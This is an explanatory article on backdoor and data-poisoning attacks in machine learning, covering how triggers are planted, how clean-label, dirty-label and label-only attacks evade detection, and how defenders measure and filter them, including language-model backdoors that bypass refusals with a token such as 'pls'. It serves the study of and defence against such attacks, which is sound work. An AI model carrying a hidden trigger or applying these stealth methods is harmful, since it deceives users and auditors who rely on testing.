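# Why Backdoor Triggers in Machine Learning Are Hard to Detect

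## What a backdoor is and what it means for one to go undetected

A backdoor in a machine learning model is behaviour that appears only when the model's input meets a condition an attacker chose. The pattern, phrase, object or topic that meets the condition is the trigger. Without the trigger, the model does its job about as well as others of its kind, so testers see little sign of the backdoor unless they already know what to test for. Researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers, face recognition systems, malware detectors and language models.

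Attackers insert most of these backdoors through the training data. A classifier, the simplest case, learns from samples. Each sample is a pair (x, y), where x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is a label that names its class. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. It doesn't check whether anyone has tampered with the samples. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. A poisoned sample is one that the attacker added or altered. Label flipping, one form of poisoning, changes only the labels, whereas a backdoor attack also needs something in the input for the model to react to.

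Write f for the trained model and T for the trigger function, the operation that puts the trigger into an input, for instance by pasting a sticker onto a picture. If c is the class the attacker wants, a backdoored model satisfies two conditions:

- f(x) = y for clean inputs x with correct label y
- f(T(x)) = c for inputs that carry the trigger

To do this, the attacker adds samples of the form (T(x), c) to the training set. If x does not belong to class c, the label is wrong and the backdoor is called dirty-label. If the attacker uses only inputs that already belong to c, the backdoor is called clean-label, and a reviewer would accept its labels as correct.

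An attacker who backdoors a language model usually wants to produce a kind of behaviour rather than a particular class. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained some models to refuse harmful requests unless they came with the token "pls". Other models in the collection wrote negatively about a particular famous person whenever that person came up, so the topic itself was the trigger.

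### The stop sign

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which NIST counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack. The researchers used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed-limit and warning signs). As triggers they tried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each roughly the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. To make a poisoned sample, they copied a training image of a stop sign, pasted a trigger onto the copy and labelled the copy as a speed-limit sign.

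Training then minimises the total error over the clean and the poisoned samples together. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write this as a sum of two terms:

total loss = Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σ loss(f(T(xⱼ)), c)

The first sum runs over the clean samples and the second over the poisoned ones. A model that ignored the yellow square would get some of the labels wrong, because nearly identical stop signs have contradictory labels. Using the square lets the model match all the labels, so training pushes the weights in that direction. The model learns the link between the square and the speed-limit label from the data, as it learns the red octagon, without anyone writing a rule for it. In the last image-processing layer of the trained networks, Gu and colleagues found neurons that became active only when the trigger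 was present.

A detector trained without a backdoor classified 90.0% of clean signs correctly, averaged over the three classes. The detector with the yellow-square backdoor classified 89.3% correctly, and misclassified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. With the flower backdoor, the detector classified 90.2% of clean signs correctly and misclassified 93.7% of stop signs bearing the flower. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

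The averages do not show that accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% in the model backdoored with the yellow square, and to 76.3% in the one backdoored with the bomb. A customer who compared either model with an honest one, class by class, might have become suspicious. But the customer Gu and colleagues had in mind outsources training because it is expensive, and accepts any model that reaches a target accuracy on held-back images. Those images include no stop signs with yellow squares, so the test never checks the second condition.

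### Measuring an attack

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned, though conventions differ slightly. Wenger and colleagues divide the number of poisoned samples by the size of the whole training set, clean and poisoned together, while the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) divides it by the size of the original dataset. The two results are nearly equal at low rates, but if the attacker adds samples without removing any, a rate of 25% under the first convention is 33% under the second.

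Attack success rates also need to be compared with the rate without a trigger. In Wenger and colleagues' face recognition experiments, which involved ten people, that rate was already about 10%, roughly what chance would give.

The amount of poisoned data an attack needs varies widely. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) pasted a picture of purple sunglasses onto 57 face images and added them to a training set of around 600,000, or about one in ten thousand. The attack succeeded up to around 90% of the time. Accuracy on clean inputs in these experiments stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained without poison. Wenger and colleagues, who photographed people wearing real objects and had a far smaller dataset, needed to poison 15–25% of it.

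A low attack success rate can make a backdoor look stealthier than it is. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, ran ten attacks under a common protocol. With 0.3% poisoning on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a plain patch trigger reached 100% attack success and left clean accuracy at 94.7%, the same as the unpoisoned model's. At the same poisoning rate on the related CIFAR-100 set, a patch attack designed to hide its poisoned samples in the network's internal representations reached only 3% attack success. If an inspector found nothing wrong with that second model, it would be weak evidence that the attack is stealthy, because the model hardly has a backdoor to find.

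### What a defender can inspect

A defender may be able to examine the training data, the trained model, or the inputs it receives in use, but few defenders can examine all three.

Someone who holds the training data can look for poisoned samples and remove them before any model learns from them. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) points out that a detector with the training set can always do at least as well as one with only the resulting model, because it can train the model itself. But the detector needs the data the model actually learned from. In the stop-sign case, the malicious trainer does the poisoning, and the customer's copy of the dataset is clean. Gu and colleagues also considered a user who downloads the backdoored US detector and retrains its last three layers on clean images of Swedish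 signs. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger.

Someone checking for a backdoor often has only the trained model. Hughes and colleagues describe an auditor who has the weights and knows what sort of misbehaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no trustworthy model to compare with, and no assurance that there is a backdoor to find. Of the 183 defence papers reviewed in *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), nearly 60% proposed methods for use after training and 33% proposed methods for use during it. Defences that clean the data beforehand were rare.

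Pichler and colleagues distinguish between deciding whether a model has a backdoor and deciding whether a particular input to a deployed model, such as a photograph or prompt, carries a trigger. The distinction is justified because a filter can block a triggered input without removing the backdoor, and correctly finding that a model is compromised does not tell its operator which inputs to block.

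### Five meanings of "undetected"

Researchers have called backdoors stealthy, invisible or undetectable on different grounds. Tajalli and colleagues treat true stealthiness as impossible to observe directly, because no finite set of tests covers every way someone might look for a backdoor. People can establish narrower claims, which come in at least five forms.

The most literal sense of "undetected" is that a person does not see the trigger. Whether they see it depends on the trigger's pattern as well as its strength. When Chen and colleagues blended images into photographs of faces at 20% opacity, the cartoon character Hello Kitty showed up like a watermark, while random noise was hard to notice. Visibility also depends on which image the person is looking at. In another of their attacks, the trigger was a pair of sunglasses that was faint in the poisoned training samples, at 20% opacity,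 but fully visible when the attacker used it. Someone reviewing the training data could therefore miss a trigger that a guard beside the camera would easily see.

A person may also see the trigger and find it ordinary. People in photographs wear glasses, scarves and bandanas, so a reviewer has no reason to single one out. But an ordinary-looking trigger doesn't hide a wrong label. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker labels a photograph of one person in sunglasses with another person's name, and a reviewer who knows the faces can catch the mistake without suspecting the sunglasses.

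A third claim is that a statistical test does not flag the poisoned sample. Chen and colleagues averaged all their training images, measured each image's distance from that average, and discarded the farthest 5%. For two of their strongest attacks, this removed none of the poisoned samples. The result applies only to a crude test on pixels. Other tests work on representations, the lists of numbers by which a network encodes an input at one of its internal layers, and according to NIST, outlier detection of that kind has been effective for image networks. The false-alarm rate matters too. A filter that discards 5% of a set of 600,000 images removes 30,000, whether or not any of them is poisoned.

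Strong evidence supports the claim that normal testing shows no change in a model with a simple backdoor. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), attacks succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, while clean accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. The largest loss of accuracy on a companion set of clothing images was 3.3 points. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains why with the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The bank tests the classifier on typical applications and finds it accurate, but the supplier can get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits of the amount requested. That pattern is too rare to turn up in a random sample of customers. In an experiment on handwritten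 digits, Gu and colleagues likewise avoided accidental triggering by putting their trigger in a corner of the image that was always dark in the clean data.

Still, a finding of "no change" applies only to the tests that somebody ran. Hughes and colleagues' backdoored language models lost very little performance on ordinary tasks, but some deviated widely on truthfulness benchmarks. Models also became broadly susceptible to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards.

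The strongest claim is that no feasible search can find the trigger, even for someone who has the model and plenty of computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues, who complain that earlier work mostly used "undetectable" colloquially, formally define two levels of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that can only query the model, and lacks the attacker's secret key, can find an input on which the model differs from an honestly trained one. White-box undetectability is stronger and requires that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with access to every weight. Their proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions. The white-box proofs apply to certain simple networks whose trainer tampers with the random numbers used in training, and Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that a backdoor made by poisoning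 data would meet the definition.

In experimental work, calling a backdoor undetected tends to mean that a particular method failed to find it. Hughes and colleagues found that search methods guided by the model's gradients never recovered the planted trigger. Whenever the backdoor worked well, they did recover it by testing about 24,000 candidate tokens one by one and ranking them by attack success. Their task was easier than a real auditor's because they had included the trigger among the candidates.

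These claims can hold separately, as a backdoor triggered by sunglasses shows. Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with and without seven everyday objects, then trained three face recognition networks on the photographs, with a quarter of the training data poisoned. With sunglasses as the trigger, attack success was between 94% and 100% and clean accuracy was between 99% and 100%. Anyone can see the sunglasses, but they are an ordinary object, and normal testing does not reveal that they are a trigger. Four well-known defences also failed to perform as expected against the physical triggers. Two of them test training samples, one checks inputs while the model is in use, and one, Neural Cleanse, searches the model for its trigger.

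Some searches can still find such triggers. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method for this kind of backdoor and applies it to a compromised network whose triggers were objects like green sunglasses or a red hat. The method's top five guesses included the right object 74% of the time, and even naive brute force reached 56%. Such triggers get past human reviewers because they are ordinary objects, which presumably also makes them easier to search for, since people ordinarily wear a limited range of things on their heads.

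*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) notes that backdoor samples with invisible triggers may stand out more in a network's representations than samples with an obvious patch. Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks. Those that slightly warp an image or reduce its range of colours barely altered the picture but often left clear traces inside the model. The clean-label attacks changed the picture more and left small traces in the weights. Hardly any of the ten left consistently little evidence across the image, the representations and the weights.

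## Backdoors compared with label flipping

Label flipping is the simplest kind of data poisoning and predates the backdoor attack by several years. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) considered an attacker who controls part of the training data of a system such as a spam filter or an intrusion detector. They showed that the attacker can subvert the training of a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. Mislabeling enough emails or network records moves this boundary. The paper also proposed a mathematical correction to make the classifier more robust.

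Some newer systems can train on the same corrupted samples repeatedly. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes an intrusion detector that keeps learning and stores old samples in a buffer to reuse in training. A corrupted sample in that buffer affects every later update.

Ordinary label flipping uses no trigger, so the model makes its mistakes on ordinary inputs, where normal testing can find them. The flipped samples also leave traces that a defender can look for before or during training.

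### Four traces of a flipped label

The most obvious trace of a flipped label is that it contradicts the input. Anyone who looks at a picture of a cat labeled "truck" can see the mistake.

A program can look for the same mistake by comparing each sample with similar ones. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, score sample i by its k nearest neighbours:

d(i) = (number of the k neighbours whose label differs from the label of i) / k

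With k = 20, a cat labelled "truck" might have 19 neighbours labelled "cat" and score 0.95. A simple rule is to delete every sample that scores above 0.5. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) instead proposes relabelling suspicious samples to match their neighbours. An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible tends to flip samples far from the boundary between classes, and those stand out most. The method can also relabel correctly labelled samples near the boundary, where the classes overlap.

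The third trace is high loss. Loss measures how badly a model's prediction fits a sample's label. Classifiers commonly use −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. A model that has learnt what trucks look like gives "truck" a low probability for the cat, so the loss is high. But a large network can eventually memorise the wrong label, and the loss then falls. The loss is therefore more useful to a defender when measured early in training or with a separate model.

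Some defences start by picking out samples whose labels look trustworthy. *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (2026) learns its representations of human activity from such samples.

The last trace is lower clean accuracy, and the size of the drop depends on the number of flips. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) flipped labels in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Clean accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points with 150 flips and by 2.5 with 1,500. Memorisation can help hide this trace too. According to Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, attacks meant to lower accuracy tend to work only on simpler models, because more expressive ones can memorise the bad samples and still do well on clean data.

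### The same traces in a dirty-label backdoor

Like label flipping, a dirty-label backdoor leaves images that don't match their labels. If the target class is "bird", most of the poisoned samples are pictures of something else labeled "bird". Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* that making the trigger invisible doesn't remove this mismatch. Because of the mismatch, the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* rates dirty-label poison as often the easiest kind to detect by filtering the training data.

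Turner and colleagues tested a basic filter of this sort. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, then used it to measure the loss on 50,000 training images, 100 of which were poisoned. About 20 of the roughly 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average, so a reviewer who checked the flagged images would probably discover the attack. Deleting those 20 would not stop it, because 80 poisoned images would remain, and Turner and colleagues had made the same kind of backdoor work very well with 75.

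Comparing each sample with similar ones should also expose many dirty-label samples, provided that similarity is measured independently of the dataset's labels. A small patch changes little of a picture, so an encoder that has never seen those labels would presumably still place a patched truck among other trucks. The poisoned model's own representations are less reliable for this comparison because training has shaped them to fit the wrong labels.

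Loss falls faster on backdoored samples than on clean ones, which is almost the opposite of what a defender used to label flipping would expect. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and compared the average loss on clean and poisoned samples. For all nine, the loss on poisoned samples fell much faster in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), and for six it was almost zero after two epochs. A model can learn a single, consistent rule such as "this patch means bird" more easily than the varied appearance of birds, which takes many examples.

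These results are consistent with those from the basic filter because the two losses come from different models. The separate classifier, trained on clean images, had learnt no connection between the patch and the label, so the poisoned samples looked mislabelled and had high loss. A model that trains on the poisoned samples learns the connection quickly, and their loss then drops. A defender who discards the samples with the highest loss under that model will mostly remove unusual clean images and keep the poisoned ones.

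Li and colleagues found that throwing out the samples with the lowest loss instead is ineffective. The loss on poisoned samples falls quickly on average, but some of them keep a high loss. Certain attacks succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned samples, so the filter can't miss many. If the defender waits beyond about the twentieth epoch, many clean samples also have a low loss.

Their defence first widens the gap in loss between clean and poisoned samples. Whenever a sample's loss drops below 0.5, training pushes it back up. This holds back the clean samples, but many poisoned ones still fall below the threshold. After 20 epochs, the defence isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. It then trains the model to do worse on those samples while continuing to learn from the rest. Against the patch attack from *BadNets*, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 3%. It was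 less effective against an attack that blends another image into the whole picture, which still succeeded 16% of the time, and one that combines features of several classes, which succeeded 30% of the time.

Low loss is a useful but not universal sign of poisoning. The loss on poisoned samples falls more slowly at lower poisoning rates, and 10% is a high rate. *BackdoorBench* (2024), which compared many attacks under common conditions, confirmed that models usually learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones. It also found cases of the *BadNets* attack in which poisoned samples had no lower loss than clean ones.

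Dirty-label attacks generally have little effect on clean accuracy at low poisoning rates, as in Tajalli and colleagues' test of a patch trigger. At a rate of 10%, however, Li and colleagues' patch attack reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.1% to 85.4%, though it reduced accuracy on traffic signs by only half a percentage point. Normal testing, which usually misses backdoors, may therefore detect a problem when the attacker poisons heavily.

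### Removing the contradiction

In a clean-label attack, a picture of a bird gets a patch and keeps the label "bird", so there is no contradiction to find.

This simple version hardly works. Turner and colleagues tried it on each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and even when they poisoned 25% of the target class, attack success exceeded 50% for only one of them. When a dirty-label sample shows a truck labeled "bird", the patch is the only feature that accounts for the label. A clean-label sample shows an actual bird, so the model can learn the label without relying on the patch.

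An attacker can strengthen a backdoor that uses correctly labelled images by first making the subject of each image, such as a bird, harder to recognise. One method uses a generative model to shift each image slightly towards another class. Another makes small changes to the pixels that increase the loss of a separately trained classifier. The attacker then adds the trigger and keeps the correct label. Because the visible content is now less useful for predicting the label, the model relies more on the trigger.

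Altering 75 images with the pixel method raised attack success above 50% on half of the classes, whereas the simple version was ineffective with fewer than 300. Accuracy on ordinary images did not appear to change, except when the researchers poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class. In that case, the model relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified that class whenever the trigger was absent.

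The training loss reveals little about a backdoor. Turner and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned samples was similar to the loss on clean samples throughout training, and often much lower. The loss on the same altered images without the trigger stayed high, which confirmed that the model was using the trigger to classify them. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily make that comparison.

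A separate classifier might still flag these samples, since the pixel changes are designed to raise such a classifier's loss. But a reviewer who then looked at the flagged picture would see a slightly odd bird labelled "bird" and would probably let it through, because the attack alters the image and leaves the label correct.

This has several costs:

- The attacker needs access to the images and a suitable model with which to alter them.
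- Larger alterations make the attack stronger but the labels less plausible. Turner and colleagues limited the changes to a level at which every image they inspected themselves still matched its label, a less demanding test than a study with independent reviewers.
- A fainter trigger needs more poison. With "dog" as the target class, 75 poisoned images were no longer enough once the researchers reduced the trigger's visibility, though attacks with more than 300 still worked.
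- Ordinary training practices can interfere. Random cropping and flipping made a trigger in one corner essentially useless, so the researchers put it in all four.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and have a lower success rate. These drawbacks have shrunk since 2019. *Narcissus* (2022) describes an attack that poisons only 0.05% of the training set (25 images in a set of 50,000) and requires representative examples of the target class, but not knowledge of the whole dataset.

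Clean-label attacks also become weaker when the training images come from a generative model. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the usual alterations hide the true class of generated images less well. On one dataset, a clean model gave poisoned natural images an average probability of 0.33 of belonging to their true class, compared with 0.45 for poisoned generated images. On a dataset of pets, the figures were 0.29 and 0.30, which support the explanation much less. When the researchers instead added the trigger during image generation, attack success rose by 46% on average.

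### A few flips aimed at one input

An attack that flips thousands of labels at random is easy to catch compared with a clean-label backdoor, but some label flipping is much harder to find.

An attacker may want the model to get only one input wrong, such as a single loan application. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) gives a method for finding a small set of training labels whose change would reverse a chosen prediction. Testing every possible set by retraining would take far too long, so the method estimates how much relabelling each training sample would change the predicted probability and uses these estimates to choose the set. One purpose is to let people challenge a model's prediction, but an attacker could use the same estimates to find which label flips would have the most effect.

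Normal testing is almost useless against such an attack. Even if the chosen input happened to be in a test set of 10,000 images, misclassifying it would reduce accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, whereas repeated training runs on the same poisoned labels differed by about 0.35 points in Dey and Islam's experiments. The flipped samples still have wrong labels, but there may be only a handful for a reviewer to find in the whole dataset, and comparing them with their neighbours may not reveal them if they lie where two classes overlap.

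The attacker gives up a lot of flexibility in return for this concealment. Label flipping affects an input chosen before training, whereas a backdoor lets the attacker choose later, by adding the trigger to almost any input.

### Backdoors made only of wrong labels

Jha and colleagues showed that label flipping can also install a backdoor. Their attack, FLIP, leaves the training images unchanged, so the trigger never appears in the data. They had in mind datasets labelled by anonymous crowd workers, where the owner controls the images but not the labels.

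The attack depends on how training changes a model's weights. The researchers first trained models on a conventional backdoor dataset, with triggers in the images, and recorded how the weights changed. They then searched for labels on the clean images that would push the weights in nearly the same direction, and used the labels with the strongest effect as the flipped labels.

With 1,000 labels flipped, or 2% of CIFAR-10, the model classified 99.4% of trucks carrying a faint wave pattern as deer. Clean accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 92.4% without poisoning. The choice of images mattered, since flipping random trucks to deer took about ten times as many flips. The attack was weaker with a trigger of three altered pixels, which reached only 30% success with 1,500 flips, and on a larger dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, where success levelled off at around 57%.

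Dey and Islam repeated the wave-pattern attack with 1,500 flips and then tried to find the flipped labels. In one version, the attack made the model classify dogs with the trigger as cats. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

The neighbour test scored 0.546, barely better than guessing, when it measured similarity in the poisoned model's own representations. It scored 0.967 with DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels, and 0.995 with a network of the same design as the poisoned one but trained on clean labels. The 0.995 result shows that the network's design did not cause the low score. Training on the wrong labels had moved the dogs mislabelled as cats in among the real cats, where their neighbours had the same label.

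High loss was a better sign of poisoning here than in most trigger-based attacks, presumably because images with flipped labels contain no trigger for the model to learn as a shortcut. A filter based on high loss in the poisoned model scored 0.757 on dogs and cats and 0.893 on trucks and deer. But to catch 90% of the flipped labels, it would have to discard 29,393 clean images out of 50,000 for dogs and cats, and 14,382 for trucks and deer. A test that compared each image with the average DINOv2 representation of each class would have to discard only 2,082 and 69.

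For trucks and deer, removing the suspicious samples (6% of the data) and retraining cut attack success from 99.7% to 0.2%, and clean accuracy recovered to 92.2%. For dogs and cats, attack success fell from 94.7% to 24.3%, although even a model trained on clean labels classified about 6% of triggered dogs as cats. SPECTRE, the defence Jha and colleagues had recommended, looks for unusual samples in the poisoned model's representations. It also stopped the truck attack, but it deleted 20% of the data, and it left attack success at 51.3% for dogs and cats.

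Dey and Islam found 265 dogs that could take the new label without conflicting with most of their neighbours' labels, but no such trucks, which may explain the difference between the two pairs of classes. When they made the attacker avoid suspicious flips, the truck attack collapsed and the dog attack weakened gradually. The class-average test was the best of those they tried against an unsuspecting attacker, but when the attacker knew about it and chose flips to evade it, it found only 1.4% of them. The neighbour test found 58.5% of the same flips. These experiments used one dataset of everyday objects, which DINOv2 already represents well, so the encoder might help much less with medical scans.

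A person might catch the original attack without any encoder. In the dog-and-cat version, 1,499 of the 1,500 flipped images had the label "cat". CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so about 23% of the images labelled "cat" were something else, and anyone who looked through a few dozen would see the problem. Counting the labels would also show too many cats and too few dogs, if the reviewer knew how many to expect. Smaller attacks would be less obvious. Jha and colleagues needed only 300 flips to reach 95.3% attack success when the trigger was black-and-white patches in the four corners. Even if all 300 had the same label, they would make up less than 6% of the images in that class.

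### Datasets that already contain mistakes

An error rate of 6% would not be unusual. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that natural mistakes affect an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm picked out likely errors, and five crowd workers judged each one that was checked. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The estimated rate was 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.83% for ImageNet, 5.85% for CIFAR-100 and 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches.

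These figures come from test sets, and training sets may be better or worse. If a training set of 50,000 images had the same error rate as CIFAR-100's test set, it would contain about 2,900 wrong labels before anyone attacked it. Adding 75 poisoned samples from a dirty-label attack would increase that number by less than 3%. A reviewer could find one of the poisoned samples, correctly decide that its label was wrong, and attribute the error to an annotator's mistake.

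Natural errors also make the automated traces less useful. On average, only 51% of the labels that Northcutt and colleagues' algorithm flagged were wrong, and for CIFAR-10 only 54 of 275 were. A team that has always trained on noisy labels also has no clean model for comparison, so it may not know its accuracy is lower than it should be.

Some flipped labels would look strange even in a noisy dataset. People mislabel things in predictable ways, and as Northcutt and colleagues point out, a tiger is more likely to be labelled "cheetah" than "CD player". Hundreds of trucks labelled "deer" would be hard to explain as honest mistakes, while dogs labelled "cat" would be easier. A reviewer can repair a mislabelled sample by correcting its label, without knowing whether the mistake was malicious. This works for flipped labels and dirty-label backdoors, but not for clean-label backdoors, because their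 labels are already correct.

The table compares the traces each kind of attack tends to leave. The loss column refers to the model trained on the poisoned data.

| Attack | Input contradicts label | Label disagrees with similar samples | Loss on poisoned samples | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many flipped labels | Yes | Yes, except where classes overlap | High until the model memorises them | Falls, especially in simpler models |
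| A few flips aimed at one input | Yes, but in very few samples | Often, but less so near a class boundary | High at first, in very few samples | No measurable change |
| Label-only backdoor | Yes | Clearly in an independent encoder, barely in the poisoned model | Often high, but overlaps with clean samples | Falls by about 2 to 3 points with 2–3% of labels flipped |
| Dirty-label backdoor | Yes | Probably, in an independent encoder | Usually falls unusually fast | Little change at low poisoning rates |
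| Clean-label backdoor | No | Not in visible content, though altered images may look unusual to an encoder | Similar to clean samples or lower | Usually little change |

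## How triggers are made inconspicuous

An attacker can hide a trigger from people by making it too faint to see, or by using something visible that looks as if it belongs. Most work on images has taken the first approach and aims to make the poisoned image indistinguishable from the original. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that during an attack, a reviewer sees only the poisoned image and has no original to compare it with. A red flower added to a photograph of a dog can therefore pass for part of the scene, as sunglasses do on a face.

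Blurring, compression or noise can wipe out a faint trigger. An ordinary object used as a trigger, such as a flower, survives all three, but it can also appear in inputs the attacker never altered and set off the backdoor by accident.

### Triggers in images

The simplest image trigger is a local patch, like the yellow square on the stop sign. It replaces a few pixels and leaves the rest of the picture alone. A blended trigger instead mixes a pattern t into the image x:

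x′ = (1 − λ)x + λt

Here λ is the pattern's opacity, and a lower value makes the trigger fainter. Every poisoned image gets the same pattern, but its visibility depends on the image underneath. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) describes a patch that partly takes on the average colour of the area it covers. Its fine texture stays the same across images, so the model has a constant feature to learn.

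Warping shifts an image's existing pixels slightly instead of adding new content, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) argue that people are good at spotting a part of a picture that doesn't belong but bad at noticing small geometric changes, which networks detect easily. Their attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, and the backdoored network classified 94.2% of clean images correctly.

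Nguyen and Tran used image warping as a trigger, but their first models learned to recognise tiny pixel artefacts left by the warping process instead of the warp itself. This made the backdoor easier for Neural Cleanse to find. They assumed the attacker controls training, and they corrected the problem by also training on images with random warps and correct labels. After that, only the chosen warp predicted the target class. An attacker who only supplies poisoned data has less control over which feature of the trigger the model learns.

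Patches, blends and warps usually apply one pattern to every image. Li, Li and colleagues argue in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* that most defences depend on this. For example, STRIP overlays other pictures on a suspicious input. This tends to change the prediction for a clean image, but a trigger that works on any picture keeps producing the target class. Li and colleagues' attack uses a neural network to hide a short message in each image as faint noise that differs from image to image. On images of 200 kinds of object, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time.

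The researchers then added the noise made for one image to another. Attack success fell to 23.3% on the object images but stayed at 98.1% on a set of faces, perhaps because faces resemble one another. The triggers still had something in common, since the same network produced them all. When the researchers used that network to hide the message in images of random pixels, the backdoor worked 99.9% of the time, so the classifier had presumably learned some general mark that the network leaves on any image.

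When the trigger is an everyday object, such as sunglasses, its angle and lighting vary between photographs, so the model has to learn the kind of object instead of a fixed arrangement of pixels. Attackers once had to photograph such triggers or paste them in by hand. Wang and colleagues automated this with a language model that suggests objects suited to the dataset and an image generator that adds them to the scene.

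### Measuring how much an image has changed

Researchers often support a claim of invisibility with a number that compares the poisoned image x′ with the original x. The simplest is the maximum pixel change:

maximum change = max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

One measure of a trigger's visibility is the largest change it makes to any pixel value, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. This measure ignores how many pixels changed, so a single white dot on a black background gets the worst possible score, while a haze over the whole picture can score well.

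Mean squared error averages the change over all n pixel values:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²

Papers usually convert the mean squared error (MSE) into the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE), measured in decibels. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Because the error is averaged over all pixels, PSNR doesn't show where the change is. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a glaring square of 400 pixels, each changed by 200 levels, gives about the same error as slightly brightening the whole scene by 18 levels.

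The structural similarity index, SSIM, is meant to be closer to human perception. It compares average brightness (μ), contrast (the variance σ²) and how closely the two patterns of light and dark match (the covariance σₓᵧ, where y is the altered image):

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical images score 1. Software commonly calculates SSIM in small windows and averages the results. A small patch affects few windows, so even an obvious one can leave the score almost unchanged. Faint noise over a clear sky can lower the score a lot because the sky has little structure of its own.

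Which trigger counts as better hidden can depend on the measure. *3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) compared several attacks on CIFAR-10. Warping had a better PSNR than an attack that reduces the range of colours (30.0 against 20.1) but a worse SSIM (0.77 against 0.92). *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of reversal. One version of its trigger had a better PSNR than an older, visible trigger (26.4 against 19.3) but a worse SSIM (0.69 against 0.82), though its fainter versions were better on both measures.

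A good score can also conflict with what people see. Li, Li and colleagues measured three triggers on the set of objects:

| Trigger | PSNR (higher means less change) | Maximum pixel change |
|---|---|---|
| White square with a cross-line | 25.6 | 236 |
| The same square, nearly transparent | 45.8 | 23 |
| Noise that differs for each image | 27.2 | 83 |

The nearly transparent square has clearly the best scores on both measures. Yet the researchers judged it quite obvious, especially against dark backgrounds, and thought their own noisier images looked natural. They were judging their own attack, but their criticism of the square is believable because a pale shape stands out on black.

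These measures all need the original image, which a reviewer of poisoned data doesn't have. They also don't measure whether a change looks odd. The red flower beside the dog, for example, would get a poor maximum-change score even though it looks normal.

### Traces in the frequencies

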